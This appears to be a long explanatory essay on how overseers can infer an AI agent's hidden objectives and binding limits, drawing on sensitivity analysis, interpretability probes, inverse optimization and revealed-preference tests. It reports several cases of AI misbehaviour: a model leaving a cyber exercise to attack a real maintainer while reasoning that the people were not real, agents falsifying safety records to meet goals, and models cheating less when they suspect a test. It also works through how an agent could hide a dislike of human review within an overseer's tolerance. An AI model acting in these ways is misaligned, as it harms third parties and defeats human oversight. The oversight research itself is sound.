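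Accuracy figures from another of their tests support the same conclusion. The full system answered 87.3% of questions correctly, and the version without multipliers answered 85.0%. Removing a limit can't lower the best achievable accuracy, so the version without multipliers must not have reached its own optimum. Since the full system accepts new budgets without retraining, an overseer can directly measure how much a search step adds to accuracy by changing the search budget.

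## What can be learned from a planner that has no written model?

An overseer can rerun almost any planner on changed inputs, such as a different search budget for CLAUSE. The overseer can do more with some trained planners, either because engineers built an optimization step into them or because the overseer can read their weights.

### A solver inside the network

In 2017 Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter introduced OptNet, a neural network in which one layer solves an optimization problem. The earlier layers turn the input into the numbers that define a quadratic program, and the solver finds the best plan and passes it to the next layer. Training the network requires a sensitivity analysis at every step, to compute how the plan would change if those numbers changed slightly.

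A linear program would give the computer little to work with. While the points for task A stay within their range, the two-task plan doesn't change at all, so training couldn't tell whether raising them would help. Diminishing returns remove the difficulty. Leave out the review limit and suppose that the first unit of A earns about 60 points, the first unit of B about 30, and each further unit of a task one point less than the unit before. The agent's problem is then to

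maximize 60*a* − ½*a*² + 30*b* − ½*b*²

subject to 2*a* + *b* ≤ 100 (GPU-hours).

With *y* as the price of a GPU-hour, the best plan satisfies three equations:

60 − *a* − 2*y* = 0 (the last bit of A just pays for its hours)

30 − *b* − *y* = 0 (so does the last bit of B)

2*a* + *b* = 100 (the limit binds)

The solution is again 40 units of A and 20 of B, at a price of 10 points per GPU-hour. The equations must still hold after a small change in the data, so we can differentiate them. Suppose the 60 rises, and write *da*, *db* and *dy* for the changes per extra point:

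*da* + 2*dy* = 1

*db* + *dy* = 0

2*da* + *db* = 0

These give *da* = 0.2, *db* = −0.4 and *dy* = 0.4. Each extra point on A's value adds 0.2 units of A, removes 0.4 units of B and raises the shadow price of a GPU-hour by 0.4 points. For an extra GPU-hour, only the right-hand sides change, to 0, 0 and 1, and the agent does 0.4 units more of A and 0.2 more of B. A limit with slack drops out of the equations because its shadow price stays at zero. If a limit is only just reached and its shadow price is zero, the derivative doesn't exist, because the plan responds differently to an increase and a decrease.

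So far an engineer has written the constraint, but OptNet can also learn constraints from examples. Amos and Kolter trained it on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and their solutions without giving it the rules, and it learned to solve such puzzles. The learned constraints have multipliers like any others, but none is labeled with a rule such as "each number once per row".

A multiplier on a learned constraint is also partly arbitrary, because the same constraint can be written at different scales. A network that learned the GPU limit from past plans might store it as 2*a* + *b* ≤ 100 or as 4*a* + 2*b* ≤ 200. Both versions allow the same plans, but the multiplier is 10 in the first and 5 in the second. The multiplier times the coefficient is the same in both, 20 points for a unit of A and 10 for a unit of B, so the overseer should use these products instead of the multiplier alone.

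Even the charges don't show where a limit came from. If a manager who disliked task A had always capped it at 30 units, the network could learn that cap as a constraint, and the multiplier would then reflect the manager's dislike as if it were a shortage. To test whether a learned limit represents GPU-hours, the overseer can change the real supply of GPU-hours and see whether the limit changes.

In 2018 Amos and colleagues extended the approach to model predictive control, learning both the controller's costs and its model of the system from demonstrations. The multipliers on the equations of motion show how much a small shift in the system's next state would change the total cost, much like the state values in reinforcement learning. Their accuracy depends on how well the network learned the costs and the physics.

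### Slopes without prices

Most trained planners contain no solver. Many are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Writing *r*(*x*) for this operation and *R* for the number of review hours, a network with three such units reproduces the two-task agent's choices with 100 GPU-hours:

*a* = *r*(*R*) − 4/3 × *r*(*R* − 50) + 1/3 × *r*(*R* − 200)

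*b* = 2/3 × *r*(*R* − 50) − 2/3 × *r*(*R* − 200)

At 80 review hours, the first two ReLU units are on and the third is off. The formulas give 40 units of A and 20 of B, and an extra hour removes a third of a unit of A and adds two-thirds of a unit of B. These slopes are exact between 50 and 200 hours, the points where a ReLU unit switches. Any ReLU network divides its inputs into regions like this one. Within each region, the same ReLU units are on and one linear formula gives the output, just as the same constraints bind throughout a critical region.

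The network does not show how many points a review hour is worth, however, because nothing in it refers to points. If a unit of A were worth 50 points to an agent instead of 40, the agent would make the same choices for any number of review hours, so the same network would describe it. Yet a review hour is worth 6.67 points to the original agent and 3.33 to this one.

The overseer can supply the missing values. At the stated 40 and 30 points, the network's response to an extra hour is worth 40 × (−1/3) + 30 × (2/3) = 6.67 points. This is the agent's gain from the hour under the stated objective, and it equals the shadow price only if the agent's plan is the best one. The agent with a hidden penalty of 10 points per review hour does 50 units of A whether it has 80 hours or 81, so its slopes and its gain are both zero. An overseer who has also solved the stated problem would see that the hour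 should have been worth 6.67 points and that the agent left it unused.

In a large network, an exact slope may hold only for a tiny change, because the number of regions can grow very quickly with the number of units. Language models pose a further difficulty because their inputs are words, and "may" can't be changed gradually into "must".

### Fitting a simple model to many runs

An overseer who can't read the weights can run the planner many times with slightly different inputs and fit a simple formula to the results. The formula's coefficients show which inputs matter most near the decision in question. LIME, a popular method, does this for machine-learning models, counting inputs more heavily the closer they are to the original.

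Planners need more care because a plan has many parts that must fit together. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) gives a small example in which the agent maximizes *x*₁ + *x*₂ subject to 4*x*₁ + 4.1*x*₂ ≤ 10. The coefficient 4.1 is uncertain, so the researchers vary it and fit separate formulas for *x*₁ and *x*₂. The agent's true plan uses only *x*₁ when the coefficient is above 4 and only *x*₂ when it is below, but the formulas blend the two. At 4.1, they predict a plan that would use 11.7 units when only 10 are available, so the agent could never choose it.

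In their method, CLEMO, the predicted score should equal the score of the predicted plan, and the predicted plan should stay within the limits. CLEMO samples perturbed problems (1,000 in most of the experiments), runs the planner on each, and fits all the formulas together, with penalties for prediction errors and for violating either requirement. It uses penalties because there may be no set of simple formulas that meets both requirements exactly. If the objective is linear and only the limits vary, ordinary separate fits already make the predicted score match the predicted plan, but the plan can still break the limits.

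CLEMO did well on 40 knapsack problems, in which the planner chooses how much of each of 25 items to pack. Compared with separate linear fits, it reduced the disagreement between the predicted score and plan by more than half and violations of the packing limit by more than 99%, while prediction error rose by 10 to 12%. Decision trees had lower prediction error than either method but violated the limit far more. CLEMO helped only a little on a delivery problem with 16 customers and four vehicles, which Google's OR-Tools heuristic had five seconds to solve. Disagreement fell by about 5% and violations by about 3%, so the formulas still predicted impossible routes.

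CLEMO can be applied to any planning program, even one that returns mediocre plans, because it describes what the program does rather than what would be best. But measuring agreement requires a written objective and limits. With a trained planner, the overseer would have to use the stated objective and limits. A persistent mismatch could mean that the planner isn't solving the stated problem, or just that a straight line fits its behavior badly.

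### Looking for search inside the network

A trained network may plan by a kind of search. If it does, the reasons for a plan could be in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that we should expect capable systems to search in this way, and that their search will work largely with constraints.

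The post starts from how people plan. Someone who needs groceries and has a full calendar looks for a free hour first, rather than listing possible trips and comparing them, because time is a taut constraint. Location is slack because there are shops everywhere, so they leave it until later. This is an example of problem relaxation, a standard technique in which the planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains and uses its solution as a guide. The technique also carries over between goals, so a person who is short of time will do well to start with the calendar whether they are planning a workout or a holiday.

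The post then argues that training favors compact solutions. A system that faces many kinds of problems can save space by learning one search procedure that accepts any goal, instead of a separate procedure for each goal. If so, an overseer might find in the system a record of which constraints are taut, and a goal stored separately from the search procedure. Changing that goal and observing how the plan changes would be a sensitivity analysis of the objective.

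This is an argument about what training should produce, and readers disputed parts of it. Ivan Vendrov replied that training favors small weights, which isn't the same as favoring a short description. He also pointed out that a procedure that calls itself on subproblems suits networks with loops, which the transformers behind today's language models lack. The post still made him substantially more inclined to expect search.

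Experiments on games support part of the argument. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from its activations where the player and the boxes would go, square by square. When they wrote a different route into the activations, the network tended to follow it. The network formed these plans over several rounds of computation and did better with extra rounds.

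Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with the engine's usual search switched off. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Overwriting the activations on certain squares of those future moves did unusually large damage to the network's choice of its current move.

In both studies, changing the activations changed the choice, which is much stronger evidence than a probe alone provides. The studies found representations of future moves, but neither shows a list of binding and slack constraints or a goal that an overseer could swap for another.

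The evidence for language models is weaker. Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids to a goal square and trained a probe to reconstruct each grid from the model's activations. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe got 75% of the squares right. It located the model and the goal roughly but did worse on the walls, which are the problem's constraints. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been correct on the reconstructed one, so many errors probably came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a different goal. But the researchers didn't alter the activations, so they can't establish that the model used this representation.

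In some mazes, a key opened a door that blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up 17% of the time, and three-quarters of its wasted moves led toward it, though the instructions gave the key no value. The researchers suspect the model learned this habit from training data, since keys matter in most games. They could detect the behavior by altering the maze and did not need access to the model's activations.

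### Changing a fact and running the agent again

For a language-model agent, the rules and the goal are mostly text, so an overseer can edit a sentence and see whether the plan changes. In *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) blanked out parts of the prompt and measured how much less likely the original plan became. On a scale of influence where 100 means complete dominance, the rules scored below 25 for every model tested. The rules still mattered, since removing them cut the share of block-stacking puzzles that Llama 3.1-70B solved from 38.8% to 9.8%.

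The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, used a similar method to investigate a real incident. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network when the model went outside the exercise and attacked the maintainer of an unrelated, real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards, took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

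During the incident, the model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so it might have stopped had it known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its history with a summary of its work. The researchers edited the summary from just before a key step and let the model continue from there. Another program made up the results of the model's actions so that nothing reached the internet. The researchers added up to 16 hints or statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.

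The additions changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but not its behavior. In separate runs, the researchers stopped the task and asked about the attack. With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers inserted a section telling the model not to attack alongside the 16 additions, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

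In the terms used for the two-task problem, whether the target was real was an input that could change without changing the plan, while an explicit prohibition usually did change it. The lack of change in the first case has several possible explanations. Harm to real people may have counted for nothing in the model's choices. It may have counted for something, but not enough to outweigh finishing the task, just as a hidden penalty can be too small to alter the 40-and-20 plan. Or the model may not have processed the facts while it was working.

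Some of the results suggest the last explanation. When the researchers asked after every step whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 answered "simulated" more often the longer it had been working, although the summary still contained the same facts. It also gave poor reasons. For example, it often inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI agent, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and think it served the goal of completing the assigned task, but say they know too little about the model's training to be sure.

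The replays covered other models too. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

### Which limit stopped the agent?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested models in 100 similar invented scenarios. The table shows how often each model carried a simulated attack through to its last stage and, when it stopped earlier, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

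| Model | Reached the last stage | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

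Although GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, different limits seem to have been binding. If the obstacles had been smaller, GPT-5.5 might have gone further, but Opus 5.5 would presumably still have stopped. An overseer could check this by removing the obstacles and running both models again. The results would be better evidence than the models' own accounts of their reasons, which the table relies on.

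Another way to test a rule is to reward the agent for breaking it. heise's *Goal or Rules* describes a benchmark that does this in 40 scenarios, the Outcome-Driven Constraint Violation Benchmark (ODCV-Bench). In one scenario, bad weather has delayed a vaccine delivery. The agent can let the driver take the required rest and arrive too late, or falsify the safety records and arrive on time, which improves its performance figures. Each scenario has two versions. In one, the agent receives explicit instructions on how to reach the goal, and in the other it only has an incentive to reach it. Violations under instruction could be simple obedience, so the incentive version gives better evidence of what the agent prioritizes. Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which newer models have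 since replaced.

These rates show that many agents will break a rule to get a result, but not how large a reward it takes. A tester could find out by raising the reward in small steps and noting where the agent switches. An agent that weighs the reward against a penalty for breaking the rule would switch once the reward exceeded the penalty, while one that treats the rule as a limit would obey it at any reward. The two could behave the same way in a test with only one level of reward.

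### Noise, wording and suspicion

A solver returns the same score each time it solves the same problem to optimality, but a language-model agent may act differently on every run. The 3 attacks in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. A tester would need around 2,400 runs of each version to reliably detect a fall from 57% to 53%, but only about 30 to detect a fall from 34% to 7%.

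Editing text also changes more than the intended fact. A sentence saying that the maintainer is real makes the prompt longer, draws attention to the maintainer and may lead the model to reason about why the sentence was included. The overseer can add control edits that change the wording but not the facts. If those change the plan as much as the edit of interest does, the result is little evidence of the fact's influence.

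Suspicion of a test is harder to control for, and it can bias the result in either direction. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test would exaggerate the danger, while a model that thinks its conduct is being checked may behave better than usual, so the test would understate it. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, though it correctly identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The later Anthropic models were much more suspicious, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models attacked less because their alignment had improved or because they recognized the test.

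Newer models seem even more likely to believe they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports figures from automated audits in which Anthropic had an investigator read its models' internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked something the model did to a belief that the situation was a test. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't say whether the belief made behavior better or worse, or by how much.

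To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, one can treat the suspicion as an input and vary it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work, and this comparison used only one task.

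Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, got a different result at OpenAI. Telling the agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved performance in opposite directions. The two results may be compatible, because the line given to Fable 5.2 also said what the benchmark measured. Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so suspecting a test doesn't always make a model look better.

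A model may believe it is in a simulation when it is not. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, which was real work, contained signs of this belief. They advise testers to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real, since Mythos 5 also described the maintainer as not real in July.

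## Can an agent's choices reveal an objective it does not state?

When the agent did 50 units of A and no B, an aversion to human review, a preference for task A or a mistake could each explain the plan. Inverse optimization starts from a plan and looks for the objectives under which that plan would have been the best. Geologists use it to estimate how long earthquake waves take to cross each underground zone, based on when the waves arrive at observation stations and the assumption that they take the fastest route.

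Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, start with a guess at the objective and find the smallest change to it that makes the observed plan optimal. They show that when the planning problem is a linear program, finding this change is also a linear program. The calculation is the same as for a weak counterfactual explanation in which only the point values may change, but inverse optimization treats the result as an estimate of the agent's actual objective rather than as a hypothetical alternative to it.

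### One plan fits many objectives

Let *v* be what a unit of A is really worth to the agent and *u* what a unit of B is worth. The plan of 40 A and 20 B uses up both limits, so it is optimal exactly when some prices *y* and *z*, neither of them negative, make both tasks break even:

*v* = 2*y* + *z* and *u* = *y* + 2*z*.

Prices of 16⅔ and 6⅔ give the stated values of 40 and 30. Prices of 10 and 10 give 30 and 30, and prices of 20 and 0 give 40 and 20. On a graph of *v* against *u*, the possible values fill a cone, a wedge with its point at zero. Its two edges follow the ratios of hours that the two tasks use under each binding constraint, 2 to 1 for GPU-hours and 1 to 2 for review. Inside the cone, a unit of A is worth between half and twice as much as a unit of B. Ahuja and Orlin give the same condition for any linear program, and limits with slack do not affect it.

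Seeing the same plan again does not change the cone. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* tested the effect of this on simulated decision-makers whose choices were observed with noise. In problems with ten decisions, the method found the exact plan in every trial once it had 1,000 observations, but the objective it returned hardly resembled the true one. On a scale where 1 means two objectives make the same trade-offs and 0 means they are at right angles, the median similarity was between 0.07 and 0.23, and it did not improve with up to 10,000 observations. One rival method reached medians of 0.28 to 0.74, which is still far from recovering the objective.

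Software that reports a single objective has to pick it from the cone by some rule, such as taking the one nearest to a starting guess. This rule is risky when an overseer uses the stated objective as the starting guess. For the 40-and-20 plan, the nearest objective is then the stated one, so every agent that chose this plan would appear honest. Asking for the whole cone is safer.

Adding a limit can narrow the cone of objectives that fit the agent's plan. If the overseer capped total work at 55 units, the agent would do 45 units of A and 10 of B, which fits only objectives that value A at between one and two times B. But changing the supply of GPU-hours or review hours never narrows the cone in this problem, because its edges depend on how many hours each task takes, not on how many are available.

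### A hidden cost of review

Suppose the agent silently counts each review hour as a cost of *w* points. A unit of A is then worth 40 − *w* to it and a unit of B 30 − 2*w*. Solving for the break-even prices gives

*y* = 16⅔ and *z* = 6⅔ − *w*.

The hidden cost is subtracted directly from the agent's price for review time. While *w* is below 6.67, that price stays positive and the plan stays the same, so the overseer cannot detect the aim from the agent's choices, however many weeks they watch. Between 6.67 and 40, the agent does 50 units of A and no B. Above 40, it does no work.

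The overseer can learn more by changing what B earns. Let B earn *p* points per unit. An agent doing only A has review hours to spare, so by giving up one unit of A it can do two units of B. It will do so once

2(*p* − 2*w*) > 40 − *w*, which means *p* > (3*w* + 40)/2.

An honest agent starts doing B when B is worth 20 points. If the overseer raises B's value from 30 and the agent adds B only at 35, then *w* is 10. The formula also works for weak aims if the overseer lowers B's value instead of raising it. For a hidden cost of 5 points, the formula gives the 27.5-point switch mentioned earlier.

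This reading assumes that the hidden objective penalizes review. An agent that secretly added 30 points to every unit of A would also switch at 35. To distinguish these two objectives, the overseer can change the review time instead of the points. If a unit of B took one review hour rather than two, the agent that penalizes review would start doing B at 25 points, while the agent that favors A would still switch at 35. Each other suspected objective may need its own experiment, and all of these experiments rely on the agent believing the new numbers.

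### How much can an agent hide?

Few overseers insist on the exact best plan, so suppose this one accepts any plan that scores within 1%, or 22 points, of the best. By the shortfall identity, each unused review hour lowers the score by 6.67 points, so the agent can leave 22 ÷ 6.67 = 3.3 hours unused and still pass. It would then do about 41.1 units of A and 17.8 of B. The same tolerance allows only 1.3 unused GPU-hours, because each one lowers the score by 16.67 points.

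The detection limit is therefore the tolerance divided by the shadow price. If the shadow price isn't unique, the overseer needs the one for losing an hour. An agent can hide the most when it diverts resources with low shadow prices, and an overseer who ranks resources by shadow price will check those resources last.

Ties allow much more. At the tie described earlier, where a unit of A earns 60 points, the shadow price of review is zero, so an agent with even the slightest dislike of review would leave 30 hours unused, and its plan would pass an exact check. A near tie has almost the same effect. With A at 59 points, doing only A loses 10 points out of 2,960, well within the 1%.

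Adding up slack over many plans lowers the limit. Saving 3.3 review hours a week comes to about 170 hours a year. A careless planner would probably waste GPU-hours in some weeks and review hours in others, while this agent would save review hours every week.

### Testing choices against every objective at once

So far the overseer has assumed that the agent's objective is linear. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem that does not require this assumption. It applies to an agent that repeatedly spends a budget at changing prices, and it provides a test of whether any single objective in which more is better could explain all the agent's choices.

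Suppose the agent has $120 a day to spend on GPU-hours and review hours.

| Day | Price of a GPU-hour | Price of a review hour | GPU-hours bought | Review hours bought | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 50 | 20 | $90 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 20 | 50 | $90 |

On each day the agent could have bought the other day's hours and kept $30, so it must prefer day 1's hours to day 2's, judging by its first choice, and day 2's to day 1's, judging by its second. No objective is consistent with both preferences. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such cycles, whether they involve two days or many.

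Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP exactly when one can find a score *U* for each day's purchase and a positive multiplier *λ* for each day such that, for any two days *s* and *t*,

*U*ₛ − *U*ₜ ≤ *λ*ₜ × (cost of day *s*'s purchase at day *t*'s prices − budget on day *t*).

The multiplier *λ* is the shadow price of the budget, or the number of points one more dollar would have added to the score that day. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) derives the inequalities from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. At the best purchase, an extra unit of each good adds *λ* times its price to the score. With diminishing returns, no other purchase can raise the score at a higher rate.

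For the two days in the table, the inequalities are *U*₂ − *U*₁ ≤ −30*λ*₁ and *U*₁ − *U*₂ ≤ −30*λ*₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −30(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible when both multipliers are positive. For longer records, a linear program can search for the scores and multipliers, so an overseer can look for shadow prices without knowing the objective.

Real agents make small errors, so a single cycle shouldn't be enough to judge an agent irrational. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes an efficiency index that allows for such errors. To compute it, one shrinks every budget by the same factor when determining what the agent could have afforded. The index is the largest factor at which the cycles disappear, so a perfectly consistent agent scores 1. In the example, the other day's purchase cost $90 out of $120, so the index is 0.75.

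Andrews proposes tests of this kind for AI systems because they need no correct answers to compare with, but he warns that a coherent agent can still have a terrible objective. An agent that bought too few review hours because it disliked human review could pass with a perfect score. The test can reject the claim that the agent pursues any single objective of this kind. It can also reject the stated objective if the overseer calculates the scores and multipliers from that objective and finds that they break an inequality. But passing doesn't identify the agent's objective. Krishnamurthy points out that if any objective in which more is better fits a finite set of choices, then a continuous one with diminishing returns also fits them, so the data can't show whether the agent's real objective has sudden jumps.

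### Rewards that behavior cannot separate

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how economists and computer scientists separately developed similar methods. Both fields found that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. For the agent that maintains a program, those reward functions can look quite different from one another.

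| State | Action | Stated points | Alternative points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Work carefully | 5 | 5 |
| Clean | Rush | 8 | 17 |
| Messy | Carry on | 4 | 3 |
| Messy | Tidy up | 0 | −10 |

An agent with the alternative objective would also work carefully and tidy up any mess it was handed, even though the objective seems to describe an agent that loves making a mess and hates tidying up. The agent gets 9 extra points for rushing, but it loses one point for every step it leaves the mess in place and 10 when it tidies up. With the discount of 10% per step, these losses exactly cancel the bonus. Clean code is still worth 50 points and messy code is now worth 35, so rushing still falls 1.5 points short of the best action and carrying on still falls 0.5 short.

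One can build such an alternative by assigning any number *Φ* to each state and adding 0.9 × *Φ*(next state) − *Φ*(current state) to the reward for each action. Here *Φ* is 10 for messy code and 0 for clean code. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that no amount of data on behavior in one environment can rule out these changes. That result covers agents that choose better actions more often but not always, which lets an observer see how much better each action is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards stay unknown in situations the agent never reaches.

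An agent that always takes the best action reveals even less. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) uses complementary slackness to describe every reward function that fits such an agent's behavior. A reward function fits if, for some set of state values, every action the agent takes has a shortfall of zero and no action has a negative shortfall. An action the agent never takes could therefore be slightly worse than the best one or disastrous.

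The stated and alternative rewards can lead to different choices when the environment changes. Suppose each point counted for 15% less with every step of waiting instead of 10%, perhaps because the project had become more likely to end at each step. An agent with the stated rewards would still work carefully, earning 33.3 points in total, compared with 32.1 if it rushed. An agent with the alternative rewards would rush and leave the mess, earning 34 points.

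An overseer can also use changes like this to narrow the set. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments with the same rewards are typically enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, provided the agent chooses better actions more often but not always. The environments must differ suitably in their discount rate or in where actions lead, and the two discount rates in the coding example would be enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether a particular set of environments is enough. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can freely choose where each action leads needs only a small number of experiments to recover as much of the reward as is theoretically possible.

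Predicting an agent's choices is easier than identifying its objective. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025), a learner watches an agent with a fixed linear objective choose under constraints that change every round, and tries to predict each choice. The guaranteed limit on the total objective value lost by following the predictions grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds adds a fixed amount to it. An overseer could reach that accuracy without learning which of the objectives consistent with the agent's choices is the true one. The guarantee weakens as the agent's suboptimal choices add up.

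### What planners at a chemical plant were pursuing

*Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to human planners at the chemical company Dow. The plant makes eight products in a fixed order, and the planners decide how long to make each one before moving to the next. The researchers knew the constraints but not how the planners weighed their goals. After interviewing a planner, they listed seven possible goals: low inventory costs, four goals about keeping stock within set ranges, regular production cycles, and few gaps in production.

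The data consisted of 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. Each of five random splits used 50 plans to estimate the weights and 20 to test them. The method chose the weights that minimized the total amount by which the past plans fell short of the best possible plans.

The weight on inventory costs came out at zero, although this was the only goal with a known price and the one a textbook model would start from. A planner confirmed that nobody calculates those costs when planning. The weights also implied that the planners preferred too much stock to too little, which the planner confirmed.

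The model with all seven goals predicted stock levels in the test plans most accurately, followed by a model with the stock ranges and then one with only inventory costs. Dixit and colleagues show the errors in charts but give no figures. Predictions were less accurate for later periods, apparently because planners take less care over parts of the plan they expect to revise.

The researchers drew 11 hypotheses from the weights, and the planner judged nine true. The planner rejected the hypothesis that planners pay more attention to stock at the end of a production run than at the start. When the researchers let the weights differ between earlier and later periods, the order reversed, matching the planner's view. The planner also rejected the hypothesis that planners balance production gaps against stock levels, saying that planners almost never leave gaps on purpose. Some past plans contained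 gaps, perhaps for reasons outside the model, and the method had to treat them as choices.

This is good evidence that inverse optimization can find real priorities from a few dozen plans, but weaker evidence that it could expose a hidden objective. The planners had no reason to conceal anything, one of them helped to write the list of goals, and the method can give weight only to goals on the list. If an agent disliked human review and its overseer had not thought to list that, the method would miss it and attribute its effect to whichever listed goal fitted best.

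### When the cause is not an objective

The gaps at the Dow plant illustrate a wider problem with inverse optimization, which attributes everything it can't otherwise explain to the objective, including false beliefs, missing constraints and poor search. Each row of this table describes an agent that chooses 50 units of A and no B at the stated values. The overseer then raises B's value from 30 points and uses the formula above to work out a hidden review cost.

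| Real cause | When the agent changes its plan | New plan | Review cost by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cost of 10 points per review hour | At 35 points | 40 A and 20 B | 10 |
| Does as much as it can of whichever task earns more per unit | At 40 points | 40 B | 13.3 |
| Believes there are only 50 review hours | At 80 points | 25 B | 40 |
| Follows an unwritten rule against B | Never | 50 A | None |

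Only the agent in the first row has a hidden objective, but the formula also gives the next two agents a review cost, which is larger than the first agent's. The new plans help to tell them apart, since only the first agent moves to the mixture that would be best under the stated values.

Beliefs are the hardest of these causes to separate from objectives. Rawat and Rust describe both their fields as assuming that people act rationally on what they believe, so a mistake about people's beliefs becomes a mistake about their preferences. Dixit and colleagues faced this problem with individual products. A heavy weight on avoiding low stock of one product could mean that its customers matter more, or that the company keeps underestimating demand for it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that actions, beliefs and goals form a triad, and that someone who sees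 only the actions is missing the other two. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far past behavior can reveal an agent's beliefs and predict what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world and derive bounds that no amount of behavioral data can improve on.

A poor fit sometimes reveals that a constraint is missing from the model of the agent. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou, 2025) gives the example of two generators that must together meet a fixed demand. As the first becomes more expensive, the cheapest plan switches abruptly from using only the first to using only the second. Someone who didn't know about the demand and tried to explain the choices with a quadratic objective would predict a gradual shift. The paper's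 method learns the constraints from the choices but assumes the objective is known, so an overseer who doubts both can't rely on it to tell which is wrong.

The usual methods return an answer even when the agent searches poorly. Kitaoka (2026) notes in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* that these methods look for weights that make the observed choices optimal, so an agent that chooses badly gets "compromise weights", which partly describe its mistakes. The paper's alternative looks for weights whose best plan is better than the agent's in every respect. This helps someone who wants a better planner, but it gives an overseer little information about the agent's objective.

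An overseer with more access can settle some of these doubts. If the overseer gives the agent more time to search and the plan changes from 50 units of A to 40 of A and 20 of B, poor search was probably the cause. If the plan changes when the overseer corrects the agent's figure for review hours, the cause was a false belief. The overseer may discover an unwritten rule only by asking the people who set the agent's task.

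## What have tests of this kind found in language models?

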